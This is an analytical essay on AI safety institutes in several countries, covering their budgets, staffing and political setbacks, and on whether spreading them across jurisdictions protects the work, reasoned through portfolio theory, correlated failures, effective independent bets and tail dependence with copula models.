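# Tail Dependence and Correlated Political Shocks: Does Spreading AI Safety Institutions Across Countries Protect Them?

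## AI safety institutions in several countries and the idea of spreading political risk

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises officials on the results. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. Nonprofit research groups and charitable funders do related work. Political decisions can affect nearly all of this work. A government can close an institute it created, cut its funding or give it a different job. One argument for having institutes in many countries is that a hostile government in one place cannot end the work everywhere. How much protection this provides depends on how often the institutes run into trouble at the same time.

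### What the institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of these institutes and has published the most about how it works. By its own account, AISI tests leading AI systems before and after companies release them, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and researches how to make such systems safer. In the tests, known as evaluations, staff assess, for instance, how much a model helps someone planning a cyber attack, how well its safeguards stand up to misuse, and whether it could copy itself or manipulate people.

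The institute also releases its testing software, Inspect, as open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. If a government closed the institute, others could still copy and use Inspect, though they would need someone else to maintain it.

Most of the institutes cannot order a company to do anything. AISI tests unreleased models because developers agree to share them. Japan's institute works through evaluation and guidance and does not issue fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The exception is the EU's AI Office, the only one of the group with real regulatory authority according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

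Nonprofit evaluators run similar tests without answering to a minister, so they can offer a second opinion on a model, and a new government cannot simply dismiss their directors. Think tanks such as Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI work on policy. Charitable funders pay for much of this work. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication on AI policy whose figures appear below. Public and private funding overlap, since AISI itself has more than £15m to give in grants to outside researchers.

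### The network and its unequal members

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members prepared to meet for the first time in San Francisco that November, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Of its ten members, four are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), three are European (Britain, France and the European Union itself), two are North American (Canada and the United States) and one is African (Kenya). In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety"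 from their own names earlier that year.

Much of the network's joint work concerns testing methods. The network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and finished its first shared guidance around the same time. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, who neither built the model nor work for its developer. The guidance explains how to define a test's purpose, make results from different testers comparable, draw out a model's best performance (capability elicitation), and keep records of a run. Individual members wrote companion pieces. Singapore's institute covered testing a whole product rather than the bare model, Canada's covered how much an evaluator should disclose when some details could help an attacker, and France's covered what to test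 first when time and computing power are short.

A list of ten members shows little about how much work goes on in each place. Australia attended from the start, but its government did not commit money for an institute until late 2025, with an opening planned for early 2026, according to Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025). The members' budgets and headcounts differ even more.

Britain is far ahead in funding and staff. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, budgeted £66m for the institute in 2025/26 and £60m for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). In a comparison using September 2025 figures, Japan's Cabinet Office put AISI's staff at 200 or more, 90 of them technical experts, with a target of 300.

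The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses the acronym CAISI. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If AISI has about 200 people, CAISI would have fewer than 70.

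Later reporting suggests a wider funding gap. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November carried by ABC News, puts the center's allocation at $10m a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The two ratios are probably compatible, because they depend on whether one counts a loan and which year's British budget one uses. Transformer's figure of $15m for the year consisted of $10m from Congress and half of a $10m loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £66m is 5.9 times $15m, and £60m is 8 times $10m. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also gives $15m as the center's operating budget, and estimates that the center would need at least $84m a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan. That is close to what Britain spends.

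In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120m (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the four years of the existing plan, the money would raise the institute's funding to £90m a year, about twelve times the American allocation without the loan.

Japan's institute is smaller again. The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, including some seconded from other bodies, and ¥380m from a supplementary budget, about £1.9m at the document's exchange rate. It called the institute's resources overwhelmingly smaller than those of Britain and America. The government has since drafted a plan to double the staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, and the prime minister has talked of expanding to about 200, the size of Britain's institute. Australia's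 institute has A$29.4m over four years, or a little over A$7m a year, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Pulse+IT gives the total as A$29.9m.

Britain accounts for about four-fifths of those four budgets combined. This estimate is rough because the budgets are from different years and the Japanese figure may not be the institute's whole income, but no plausible correction would make the shares close to even.

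### Capacity, and four ways to lose it

Capacity is the staff, money, legal authority, tools and model access that let an institution do AI safety work. AISI, for example, has a budget, more than 100 technical staff, its Inspect evaluation software, priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5bn, and early access to unreleased models. It has very little legal authority, so it relies heavily on that early access.

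A jurisdiction is a country, or the European Union, whose government can create, fund, redirect or close an institution. The EU has its own entry because a new government in a member state such as France could redirect that country's institute, INESIA, while the AI Office in Brussels carried on under the European Commission.

A political shock is a change of government, policy or public mood that threatens an institution's capacity, and it can happen without an election. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason.

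A loss is the closure of an institution, or a cut in its capacity deep enough to stop its safety work. It would be a loss if Congress ended CAISI's funding and the Commerce Department reassigned the center's staff. Burns's removal alone was not a loss, because the center kept testing models. Whether a cut is deep enough to count is a matter of judgement. Four kinds of event can cause a loss.

Closure is the easiest political risk to recognise. An institute is easier to close when no statute requires it to exist, and CAISI's duties are not set in law. Transformer argued that writing them into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI. A bill before the House Science Committee in June 2026 would have written them into law and raised CAISI's funding to $20m.

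The planned fall in AISI's budget from £66m to £60m is a 9% cut, and because the £60m stays flat until 2029/30, inflation would reduce its value a little more each year. DSIT described the lower sum as enough to maintain current operations, so the cut would not have come close to causing the loss of the institute, and the £120m has since superseded that plan. On the figures above, the same £6m cut would wipe out the entire budget of the Australian or Japanese institute.

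In a change of mandate, the government alters what an institution does or whom it serves but leaves its name, building and most of its money in place. This kind of change is the hardest to judge from outside. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. By November, according to the Associated Press, the center had no permanent director and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three of the center's senior officials would move there. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right. If the center tests models thoroughly but shares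 its results only with the White House, it still has capacity, but the public and other governments benefit much less from it.

Losing access to models can stop an institute's most distinctive work even if it keeps its staff and budget. AISI briefly lost access in the autumn of 2026, when the White House, which does not control the institute, asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. Access returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute can no longer take its early access for granted.

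### The hedging argument and a warning from finance

Hedging means arranging things so that a failure in one place does less damage overall. The simplest argument for spreading AI safety institutions across countries is that every government changes eventually, and some will be hostile or indifferent to the work. Governments change at different times because countries have different elections, parties and disputes. Work spread over several countries should therefore outlast any one government, since political trouble in one country usually won't coincide with trouble in the others.

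Events in the first half of 2026 fit the argument fairly well. While the White House was dismissing CAISI's director and blocking its publications, Britain's AISI kept testing American models. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Part of that difference is due to AISI's larger size, and it might have found more in a calm year too. Still, an institute outside Washington was testing the models, and its results were published.

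The example leaves open how far the hedge would work in the other direction. If ten institutes were equal, losing one would remove a tenth of total capacity. But AISI receives four-fifths of the money in the four budgets above, so a hostile government in London would do far more damage than one in Canberra or Tokyo. The 31 people in Tokyo probably could not take over the testing that 200 people do now at AISI.

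In finance, a portfolio is everything an investor owns. A return is the gain or loss on it over some period as a share of its starting value, so £100 that becomes £95 in a year has returned minus 5%. Diversification means dividing something of value among several holders or investments so that one failure does not destroy all of it. Someone who puts a third of her savings into an airline, a third into a supermarket and a third into a fish farm loses at most a third of them if the airline alone goes bankrupt. The world's AI safety institutions are loosely a portfolio, with capacity as the thing of value and a year's change in capacity as the return.

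Investments that seem independent in ordinary years often fall together in a crisis. An investor who judges her protection by the ordinary years may therefore have much less than she expects when she needs it.

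## How much protection spreading gives, and the limit set by partial correlation

Whether five institutes in five countries are safer than one big institute depends on what people want to protect. Spreading does not change average capacity across good and bad futures. It greatly raises the chance that at least one institute survives, which might be enough for someone who worries mostly about losing everything, since that institute's staff and software could help other countries start again. Others might need a working minimum, such as two institutes that can check each other's test results, and spreading can raise or lower the chance of keeping that.

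### Five equal institutes

In this invented example, five countries each have an AI safety institute of the same size, and each institute has a 17% chance of loss in the next ten years, equivalent to a steady risk of about 1.8% a year. As before, a loss is a closure or a cut deep enough to stop the safety work, so each institute ends the decade either lost or intact. The 17% is not an estimate for any real institute, and real institutes differ in size.

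Suppose for now that the losses are independent. Learning that one institute had closed would then be no reason to change the estimated chance of closure for each of the other four.

If one large institute held all the capacity and had a 17% chance of losing it, the expected loss (the average over many imagined decades) would be 17% of capacity. If five institutes each held a fifth of the capacity and had the same 17% chance of losing it, each would add a fifth of 17% to the expected loss, so the total would still be 17%. This is true whether or not the losses are independent, because the expected value of a total is always the total of the expected values.

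*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper that began modern portfolio theory, deals with the same problem for investors. An investor who cares only about expected return should put all her money into the security with the highest one, and if several tie, she has no reason to prefer a mixture. Markowitz rejected this rule because people do diversify and are sensible to do so. Similarly, a planner who cared only about expected capacity would put every tester in the safest country, and would be indifferent between one country and five if all were equally safe. To prefer spreading, she has to care about how much the outcome varies, for example because she thinks the first surviving institute is worth much more than the fifth.

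Spreading institutes across countries raises the chance of losing at least one but lowers the chance of losing them all. If each of five institutes independently has an 83% chance of surviving, the chance that all five survive is 0.83⁵, or 39%, which leaves a 61% chance of losing at least one. The chance of losing all five is 0.17⁵, or 0.014%, about one in 7,000.

Spreading institutes across five countries makes losing at least one more likely, because a single hostile government is enough to cause a loss. Losing all of them becomes less likely, because all five governments would have to be hostile in the same decade. With two institutes, the chance of losing at least one is 31% and the chance of losing both is 2.9%. With three, the chance of losing at least one is 43% and the chance of losing all three is 0.49%. Each additional independent institute divides the chance of total loss by nearly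 six.

### When several must survive

Engineers call a system k-of-n if it has n parts and works as long as at least k of them work. *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (2016) treats series and parallel systems as special cases of this design. A series system, like a chain, needs every part to work (n-of-n), while a parallel system needs only one (1-of-n).

Suppose there are three institutes and the aim is to keep at least two, so that each can repeat the other's tests. If each institute survives with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least two survive is 3s² − 2s³. With s at 83%, that is 92%. A single institute would survive 83% of the time and would have no second institute to check its results.

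The table gives the chance that the five invented institutes fall short of each minimum within ten years if their losses are independent. One large institute with the same total capacity would have a 17% chance of failing, whatever the minimum.

| Institutes that must survive | Chance of falling short |
| --- | --- |
| All five | 61% |
| At least four | 20% |
| At least three | 3.7% |
| At least two | 0.36% |
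| At least one | 0.014% |

If the job needs four-fifths of total capacity, five small institutes are slightly riskier than one large one, because losing two stops the work and the chance of losing two or more is 20%, compared with a 17% chance of losing the single institute. If three-fifths is enough, spreading cuts the risk from 17% to under 4%. So spreading protects the work only when the institutes together have enough spare capacity. Checking a result might take two institutes, but testing every new model within a few weeks of its release might take most of the staff in all of them.

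All of these figures rely on independence. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), who study engineering risk, reported that programme managers commonly believe adding a redundant component halves the chance of failure. They wrote that this is true only when the components fail independently, which is rare because the same external load often acts on both. A redundant component usually still helps, but by less than the managers think.

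### Correlation between two yes-or-no events

Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities move together on average. To apply it to losses, write 1 for an institute that the world loses and 0 for one that survives. The covariance of two quantities is the average of the product of their deviations from their own averages. For ones and zeros with the same probability p, it simplifies to the chance that both events happen minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together, and here that product is p(1 − p). So

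ρ = (chance of losing both − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Two of the five institutes each have a 17% chance of being lost. If their losses were independent, both would be lost 2.9% of the time (0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289). If both were instead lost 7.3% of the time, the correlation ρ between their losses would be (0.073 − 0.0289) / (0.17 × 0.83) = 0.31.

If the first institute is lost, the second has a 43% chance (7.3/17) of being lost too, compared with 12% if the first survives. The difference is 31 percentage points, which matches the correlation of 0.31 because the two are equal for any pair of events with the same probability.

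A positive correlation also raises the chance that both institutes survive the decade, from 68.9% under independence to 73.3%. The chance of losing exactly one falls from 28.2% to 19.4%. Someone who wanted to avoid any loss would prefer the correlated pair.

Pairwise correlations are enough to work out how much the number of institutes lost varies, but not how often the world loses three, four or all five. Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, gives a family of examples in which the reliability of a k-of-n system changes although the relationship within every pair stays the same.

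### The variance of an average

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expected value, and the standard deviation is its square root. For a set of institutes, the useful quantity is the share of the world's capacity lost in a decade. Its expected value is 17% no matter how many institutes there are, and its variance measures how far a typical decade departs from that.

The simplest case is a mixture of two investments, for which Sharpe (1964) wrote out the formula in *Capital Asset Prices*. With half the money in each, and the same variance σ² for both, the mixture's variance is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between them. If the two always move together (ρ = 1), the mixture is as risky as either one. With ρ = 0 the variance halves, and with ρ = 0.31 it falls by about a third.

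For n equal quantities, add up all the variances and covariances. The sum X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ has n variance terms, each equal to σ². It also has n(n − 1) covariance terms, one for every ordered pair, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches ρσ². If the correlation is positive, the variance of the average can't fall below that, however many quantities are averaged, because the number of covariance terms grows roughly with the square of n, while the number of variance terms grows only in proportion to n. In a large group, the variance of the average therefore depends almost entirely on how the members vary together.

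In the example, the share lost with a single large institute has a variance of 0.1411, or a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Five independent institutes reduce the standard deviation to 17 points. If the institutes' losses have a correlation of 0.31, five institutes reduce it only to 25 points, and adding more similar institutes can't bring it below 21. At that correlation, going from one institute to five removes 13 points, and adding any number beyond five removes at most 4 more.

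Markowitz based his case for careful diversification on this limit. He argued that diversification "cannot eliminate all variance". Returns are "too intercorrelated", he wrote, for the law of large numbers to make the actual return almost equal to the expected one, as investors had assumed it would with enough securities. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls the limit the "law of the average covariance".

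The limit also appears when people measure risk by large losses instead of variance. Banks often use value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability, or expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond it. *Diversification quotients based on VaR and ES* (2023) uses a measure that is close to zero for a well-diversified portfolio. The measure falls to zero as the number of independent holdings grows, provided that extreme losses are not too common, but it need not do so for interchangeable, correlated holdings. In the correlated case, the paper's upper bound on the value the measure approaches contains the same term, the correlation times the variance, and is zero only when the correlation is zero.

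### Counting correlated institutes as independent ones

The variance formula makes it possible to express five correlated institutes as a smaller number of independent ones. The average of m independent quantities has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the n correlated quantities gives

1/m = [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n, and so m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The effective number m is how many fully independent institutes would reduce variance as much as the existing correlated ones do. With ρ = 0.31, five institutes count as 5/2.24, or about 2.2. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which here is about 3.2.

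| Number of institutes | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.31 | ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Lowering the correlation between institutes can reduce variation far more than adding institutes. Five institutes with a correlation of 0.1 protect against variation better than any number with a correlation of 0.31.

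The formula comes from *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* (Medo, Yeung and Zhang, 2008), which applies it to the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Daily prices from April 2004 to December 2007 gave an average correlation of 0.322, which happens to be close to the one in the invented example. At that correlation, the 30 stocks counted as about 2.9 independent ones. As a check, the paper also divided the average variance of the individual stocks by the variance of the index, which gave 3.3. By either measure, an investor holding all 30 stocks had about as much protection as one holding three uncorrelated stocks.

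*How many independent bets are there?* makes the same distinction for fund managers. Standard theory ties a manager's success to the square root of the number of bets she makes. Ten stocks would give her a factor of 3.16 only if they were independent bets, which they rarely are.

The ceiling of 1/ρ assumes that every pair has the same correlation and that every holding is the same size. Real correlations differ from pair to pair, so an investor can hold more of the stocks that are less correlated with the others. When Medo and colleagues allowed for this, the effective number kept growing past 100 stocks, whereas for equal holdings it levelled off at about ten. AI safety institutes offer less room for this adjustment, because each government sets its own budget and nobody manages the whole portfolio. A charitable funder could still favour countries whose politics differ from the rest.

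The effective number is lower when the institutes differ in size. If they are independent, it is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the total budget. Britain holds about four-fifths of the four budgets compared earlier, and 0.8 squared is 0.64, so those four institutes count as at most 1.6 even if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.31, they count as at most 1.3. This calculation assumes that a given percentage cut is equally likely everywhere, which may be wrong, but Britain's share is so large that other reasonable assumptions would give similar answers.

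Medo and colleagues also simulated an investor who misjudges the correlation. The true value was 0.2, and she chose her stake to make her wealth grow fastest in the long run. Assuming too high a correlation lost her a little growth, but if she assumed zero, she staked far too much and could end up poorer. Funders of AI safety work face a similar imbalance, though they aren't placing bets of this kind. A funder who believes the institutes are independent may decide that she doesn't need reserves or emergency plans, and that mistake could do much more harm than unnecessary caution.

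### Shared risk and local risk

The variance formula can also be written as

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The left-hand term is the shared part of the risk, which stays the same however many institutes there are. The right-hand term is the local part, which is divided by the number of institutes. In the example, 31% of each institute's variance is shared and 69% is local. With five institutes, the local part falls to about 14% of the original variance while the shared part stays at 31%, so about 45% remains.

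Sharpe turned this split into a theory of prices. He compared the return on a single asset with the return on a well-diversified combination of assets. He called the part of the asset's movement that follows the combination systematic risk, and the uncorrelated remainder unsystematic risk. He suggested that well-diversified portfolios move together because they all depend on the overall level of economic activity. Diversification then lets an investor escape every risk except swings in the economy. She earns a higher expected return for bearing that risk, but nothing extra for a local risk that she could have diversified away.

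For institutes, a common factor is a single influence to which several of them are exposed at once, such as a worldwide change of mood about regulating AI. A simple model writes the change in the capacity of institute i as

Xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢF + eᵢ.

F is the common factor, bᵢ is the institute's exposure, meaning how strongly it reacts to F, aᵢ is a constant, and eᵢ covers local events, such as a budget dispute or a minister who dislikes the director. When every institute has the same exposure and the local events are unrelated, the correlation between any two institutes is the share of their variance that comes from F. Averaging makes the local events cancel out, because a bad year in Tokyo often coincides with a good one in Ottawa. The factor pushes every institute the same way, so averaging doesn't reduce its effect.

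The factor can be hidden. To simulate correlated yes-or-no outcomes, Medo and colleagues drew a hidden outcome and then made each asset more likely to match it. This made the assets correlated even though they had no influence on one another. Two governments could cut their institutes in the same year for a similar reason, without either watching the other.

Exposures to the shared factor probably differ a great deal between countries, so planners can reduce the shared risk by including countries that are less exposed. Suppose that four of five institutes react equally to the factor and the fifth doesn't react at all. The average exposure is then four-fifths of what it would be if all five reacted equally, and since variance depends on its square, the shared part of the variance is 64% as large. Markowitz said that sixty different railway securities would not be as well diversified as a portfolio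 of the same size with some railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time. Similarly, if institutes in the same political family have a correlation of 0.31, ten in one family count as 2.6 independent ones, while five in each of two unrelated families count as 4.5.

Real institutes may have more than one factor in common. In his Nobel lecture, *Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings*, Sharpe (1990) warned that there is no reason to expect two securities' returns to be unrelated once the market's influence is removed, which is why many investors use models with several factors. France's INESIA and the EU's AI Office might both react to a worldwide mood and to European politics, which would barely affect Singapore. Treating everything outside the worldwide factor as local would then make the European institutes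 look more independent than they are. In the stock market, Medo and colleagues found that for portfolios of more than about ten stocks, sorting the companies into nine industries gave a better estimate of the effective number than a single average correlation did.

Engineers reached a similar conclusion about common-cause failures, in which one event or process disables several parts together. Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, explained in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. He wrote that these failures usually make up about a tenth of all failures, and concluded that where they matter, adding identical units beyond two or three helps little. He recommended different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared control, power or location. If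 a tenth of the 17% risk in the example came from events that ended all five institutes together, the chance of losing all five would be at least 1.7%, more than a hundred times the chance if the risks were independent. Jones's estimate is for machines, and the right figure for governments may be very different.

### What negative correlation would add

The discussion so far has assumed that the correlation is zero or positive, and Sharpe thought that correlations between investments usually fall between 0 and 1. A negative correlation would mean that trouble for one institute tends to coincide with safety or growth for another. This could happen if a government hired the staff of an institute that another country had closed, or raised its own institute's budget because an ally had cut back. In the variance formula, a negative ρ gives a result below σ²/n, so the institutes would protect each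 other better than independent ones could. Medo and colleagues noted that two assets with a correlation of −1 can cancel each other's variance completely. Five institutes with a correlation of −0.1 would count as more than eight independent ones.

Yes-or-no losses can't be that negatively correlated when they are uncommon. If two institutes each have a 17% chance of loss per decade, their correlation is lowest when they are never lost in the same decade, and it is then −0.0289/0.1411, or about −0.2. If this held for every pair among the five, the world would lose exactly one institute in 85% of decades and none in the other 15%. The chance of losing at least one would be the highest possible, at 85% compared with 61% under independence, but at least four institutes would always survive.

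The larger the group, the less negative its average correlation can be. If one institute tends to gain when a second loses, and the second tends to gain when a third loses, then the first and third will tend to move together. Since a variance can't be negative, the average correlation among n equal institutes can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). The lowest possible value is −1 for two institutes, −0.25 for five, and about −0.11 for ten.

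## Tail dependence: why an average correlation says little about the worst case

The budgets of two AI safety institutes could have a correlation of 0.31 because they drift up and down together a little every year, or because they are unrelated in nearly every year and collapse together in a rare crisis. The variance formula treats the two cases alike because it uses only the correlation to describe the relationship. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing every institute at once.

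Tail dependence is the probability that one quantity takes an extreme value given that another does, in the limit of ever more extreme values. Hult and Lindskog (2007), in *Mathematical Modeling and Statistical Methods for Risk Management*, show that pairs of quantities with the same correlation can have very different tail dependence. They plot two pairs in which every quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. Both pairs have a correlation of 0.8, but one has a tail dependence of 0.62 and the other has none.

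### Ranks and copulas

A cut that Britain's AISI could absorb would wipe out Japan's institute, so an extreme year means different things for different institutes. To put them on one scale, we can replace each year's change in capacity with its rank, the share of that institute's years that were as bad or worse. A year with a rank of 0.05 is among that institute's worst 5%. Whatever the original numbers looked like, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each is a uniform variable. U and V denote the ranks of two institutes.

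A copula is the joint distribution of the ranks:

C(u, v) = the probability that U ≤ u and V ≤ v.

C(0.05, 0.05) is the chance that both institutes have one of their worst-5% years in the same year. If those years occur independently, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they always coincide, it is 5%, the highest possible value.

Sklar's theorem shows that any joint distribution can be split into the distribution of each quantity and a copula that links them. The copula is unique if the quantities are continuous. Converting budgets to yen or taking their logarithms doesn't change their ranks, so the copula stays the same. Taking logarithms can change the correlation, even though the two institutes are related exactly as before.

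If one institute has a year among its worst u, the chance that the other does too is C(u, u)/u. The coefficient of lower tail dependence is the limit of that chance:

λ = lim C(u, u)/u as u goes to 0.

The ratio is u²/u = u for independent institutes, which shrinks to zero, and always 1 for institutes in lockstep. Upper tail dependence is the corresponding limit for very good years, and it can differ from lower tail dependence. The Clayton and Gumbel families of copulas, both given by Hult and Lindskog, show this. A fair comparison gives both copulas the same Kendall's tau, a measure of dependence that uses only ranks. Tau is the chance that two randomly chosen years rank in the same order for both institutes, minus the chance that they rank in opposite orders. With a tau of 0.5, the Clayton copula has a lower tail dependence of 0.71 and an upper one of 0, while the Gumbel copula has a lower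 one of 0 and an upper one of 0.59. If one institute has a year among its worst 1%, the other does too with a probability of 71% under the Clayton copula and 15% under the Gumbel.

### The Gaussian copula and the t copula

The Gaussian copula is the dependence found in normally distributed quantities, and banks used it before 2008 to value bundles of loans. Its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. To see why, take two standard normal quantities with correlation ρ and suppose that one of them has fallen to a very low value x. The other is then normal with an average of ρx and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The chance that it has fallen at least as far is

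Φ(x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The tail dependence is twice the limit of this chance, because either quantity can be the one that sits exactly at x while the other lies beyond it. As x goes to minus infinity, so does the number inside the brackets, and the chance goes to zero.

With a correlation of 0.5, when one quantity falls 5 standard deviations, the other falls only 2.5 on average. To match the first, the second must fall another 2.5 for unrelated reasons, which is 2.9 times the standard deviation it has left once the first is known. If the first falls 10, the unrelated drop must be 5.8 of these smaller standard deviations. The more extreme the first fall, the larger the unrelated drop needed to match it.

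The Student t distribution behaves differently. One way to produce it is to draw correlated normal quantities and multiply all of them by the same random number, which is usually moderate and occasionally very large. When it is large, every quantity tends to be far from its average at once. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, sets how often that happens, and a low ν means frequent extremes. The tail dependence of the t copula is

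λ = 2t(−√(ν + 1) × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where t is the distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4 degrees of freedom, the number inside the brackets is −√5 × √(1/3), or −1.29. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 about 12.7% of the time, and doubling that gives a tail dependence of 0.25.

The table gives the chance that one quantity is in its worst u given that the other is, for a correlation of 0.5.

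| Worst share of years, u | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Someone with a few decades of data would struggle to tell the copulas apart at the 5% level, but at the 0.1% level a joint disaster is five times more likely under the t copula.

The t copula has some tail dependence even at zero correlation (0.08 with 4 degrees of freedom). Hult and Lindskog simulated 100 loans, each with a 15% chance of default, using uncorrelated hidden variables to decide the defaults. Under the Gaussian copula, where zero correlation means independence, the number of defaults ranged from about 5 to 30. Under a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, it ranged from almost none to about 60.

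### Mistaken beliefs about correlation

Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, used counterexamples to refute several common beliefs about correlation. They traced these beliefs to a habit of treating all quantities as if they followed elliptical distributions, such as the normal and Student t. Correlation largely behaves as people expect in those distributions.

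Knowing how each quantity behaves alone, and the correlation between them, is not enough to know how they behave together, as Hult and Lindskog's two pairs with a correlation of 0.8 show.

It is also a mistake to assume that any two quantities can have any correlation between −1 and 1. The yes-or-no losses in the last section are one exception, since two events with a 17% chance can't have a correlation below about −0.2. The highest possible correlation can also be less than 1. Take a normal variable Z, and let one quantity be e^Z and the other e^(3Z). Each determines the other exactly, their ranks always agree and their tail dependence is 1. Their correlation is only 0.16, because the second quantity has such enormous values that no straight line fits the data well. A small correlation between two very uneven quantities is therefore weak evidence that they are unrelated.

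A further belief is that value at risk is highest when the holdings are perfectly dependent, and that can be wrong too.

### When institutes share a common factor

The factor model from the last section, X = a + bF + e, has a shared factor F, an exposure b and local noise e. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, calculated the tail dependence this model produces between a stock and the market, with the market as F. The amount depends on how heavy the tail of F is compared with the tail of e.

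A heavy tail here means one that follows a power law, where the chance of an event larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−ν) and ν is the tail index. If ν is 3, an event twice as large is eight times rarer. A low index means very large events are fairly common. The tail of a normal distribution thins out faster than any power law.

If the factor has a thin tail, such as a normal one, the tail dependence is zero whatever the noise looks like. Malevergne and Sornette call this somewhat counter-intuitive, since one might expect a factor with a fatter tail than the noise to dominate the extremes. The likely intuition is that a normal factor that passes an extreme level usually passes it only slightly, so a little noise decides whether the stock also passes its own extreme level. A factor with a power-law tail often passes the level by a wide margin, so ordinary noise hardly matters.

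If both the factor and the noise follow power laws, there are three possible results:

- If the factor has the heavier tail, the tail dependence is 1.
- If the noise has the heavier tail, it is 0.
- If the tail indexes are equal, it lies in between.

In a companion paper, *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, Malevergne and Sornette give the formula for equal indexes when both parts follow Student distributions:

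λ = 1/(1 + (s/(bS))^ν),

where s is the scale of the noise and S the scale of the factor. Suppose ν is 3. If the noise is as large as the factor's effect, s = bS, the tail dependence is 1/2. If the noise is twice as large, it is 1/9, and if it is half as large, it is 8/9. For two stocks that share a factor, the tail dependence between them is the smaller of their two coefficients with the factor.

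Malevergne and Sornette estimated these coefficients for 12 large American stocks against the Standard & Poor's 500 index, using prices from 1991 to 2000. For falls in price, the coefficients ranged from 0.04 for Philip Morris and Texaco to 0.17 for Texas Instruments. They were generally a little lower for rises, which means large losses coincided slightly more often than large gains. A portfolio of the four stocks with the lowest coefficients shared only one large drop with the index, while a portfolio of the four with the highest shared several. The first portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the second. Malevergne and Sornette describe this as almost no loss in performance, though the ratio is about a sixth lower.

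Their other test used the market's ten largest daily losses from 1962 to 2000. The estimated coefficients matched the share of those days on which individual stocks also had extreme losses, except for a bias that they link to the crash of October 1987. Ten days is a small sample, but the match is more convincing because they didn't use those days to make the prediction.

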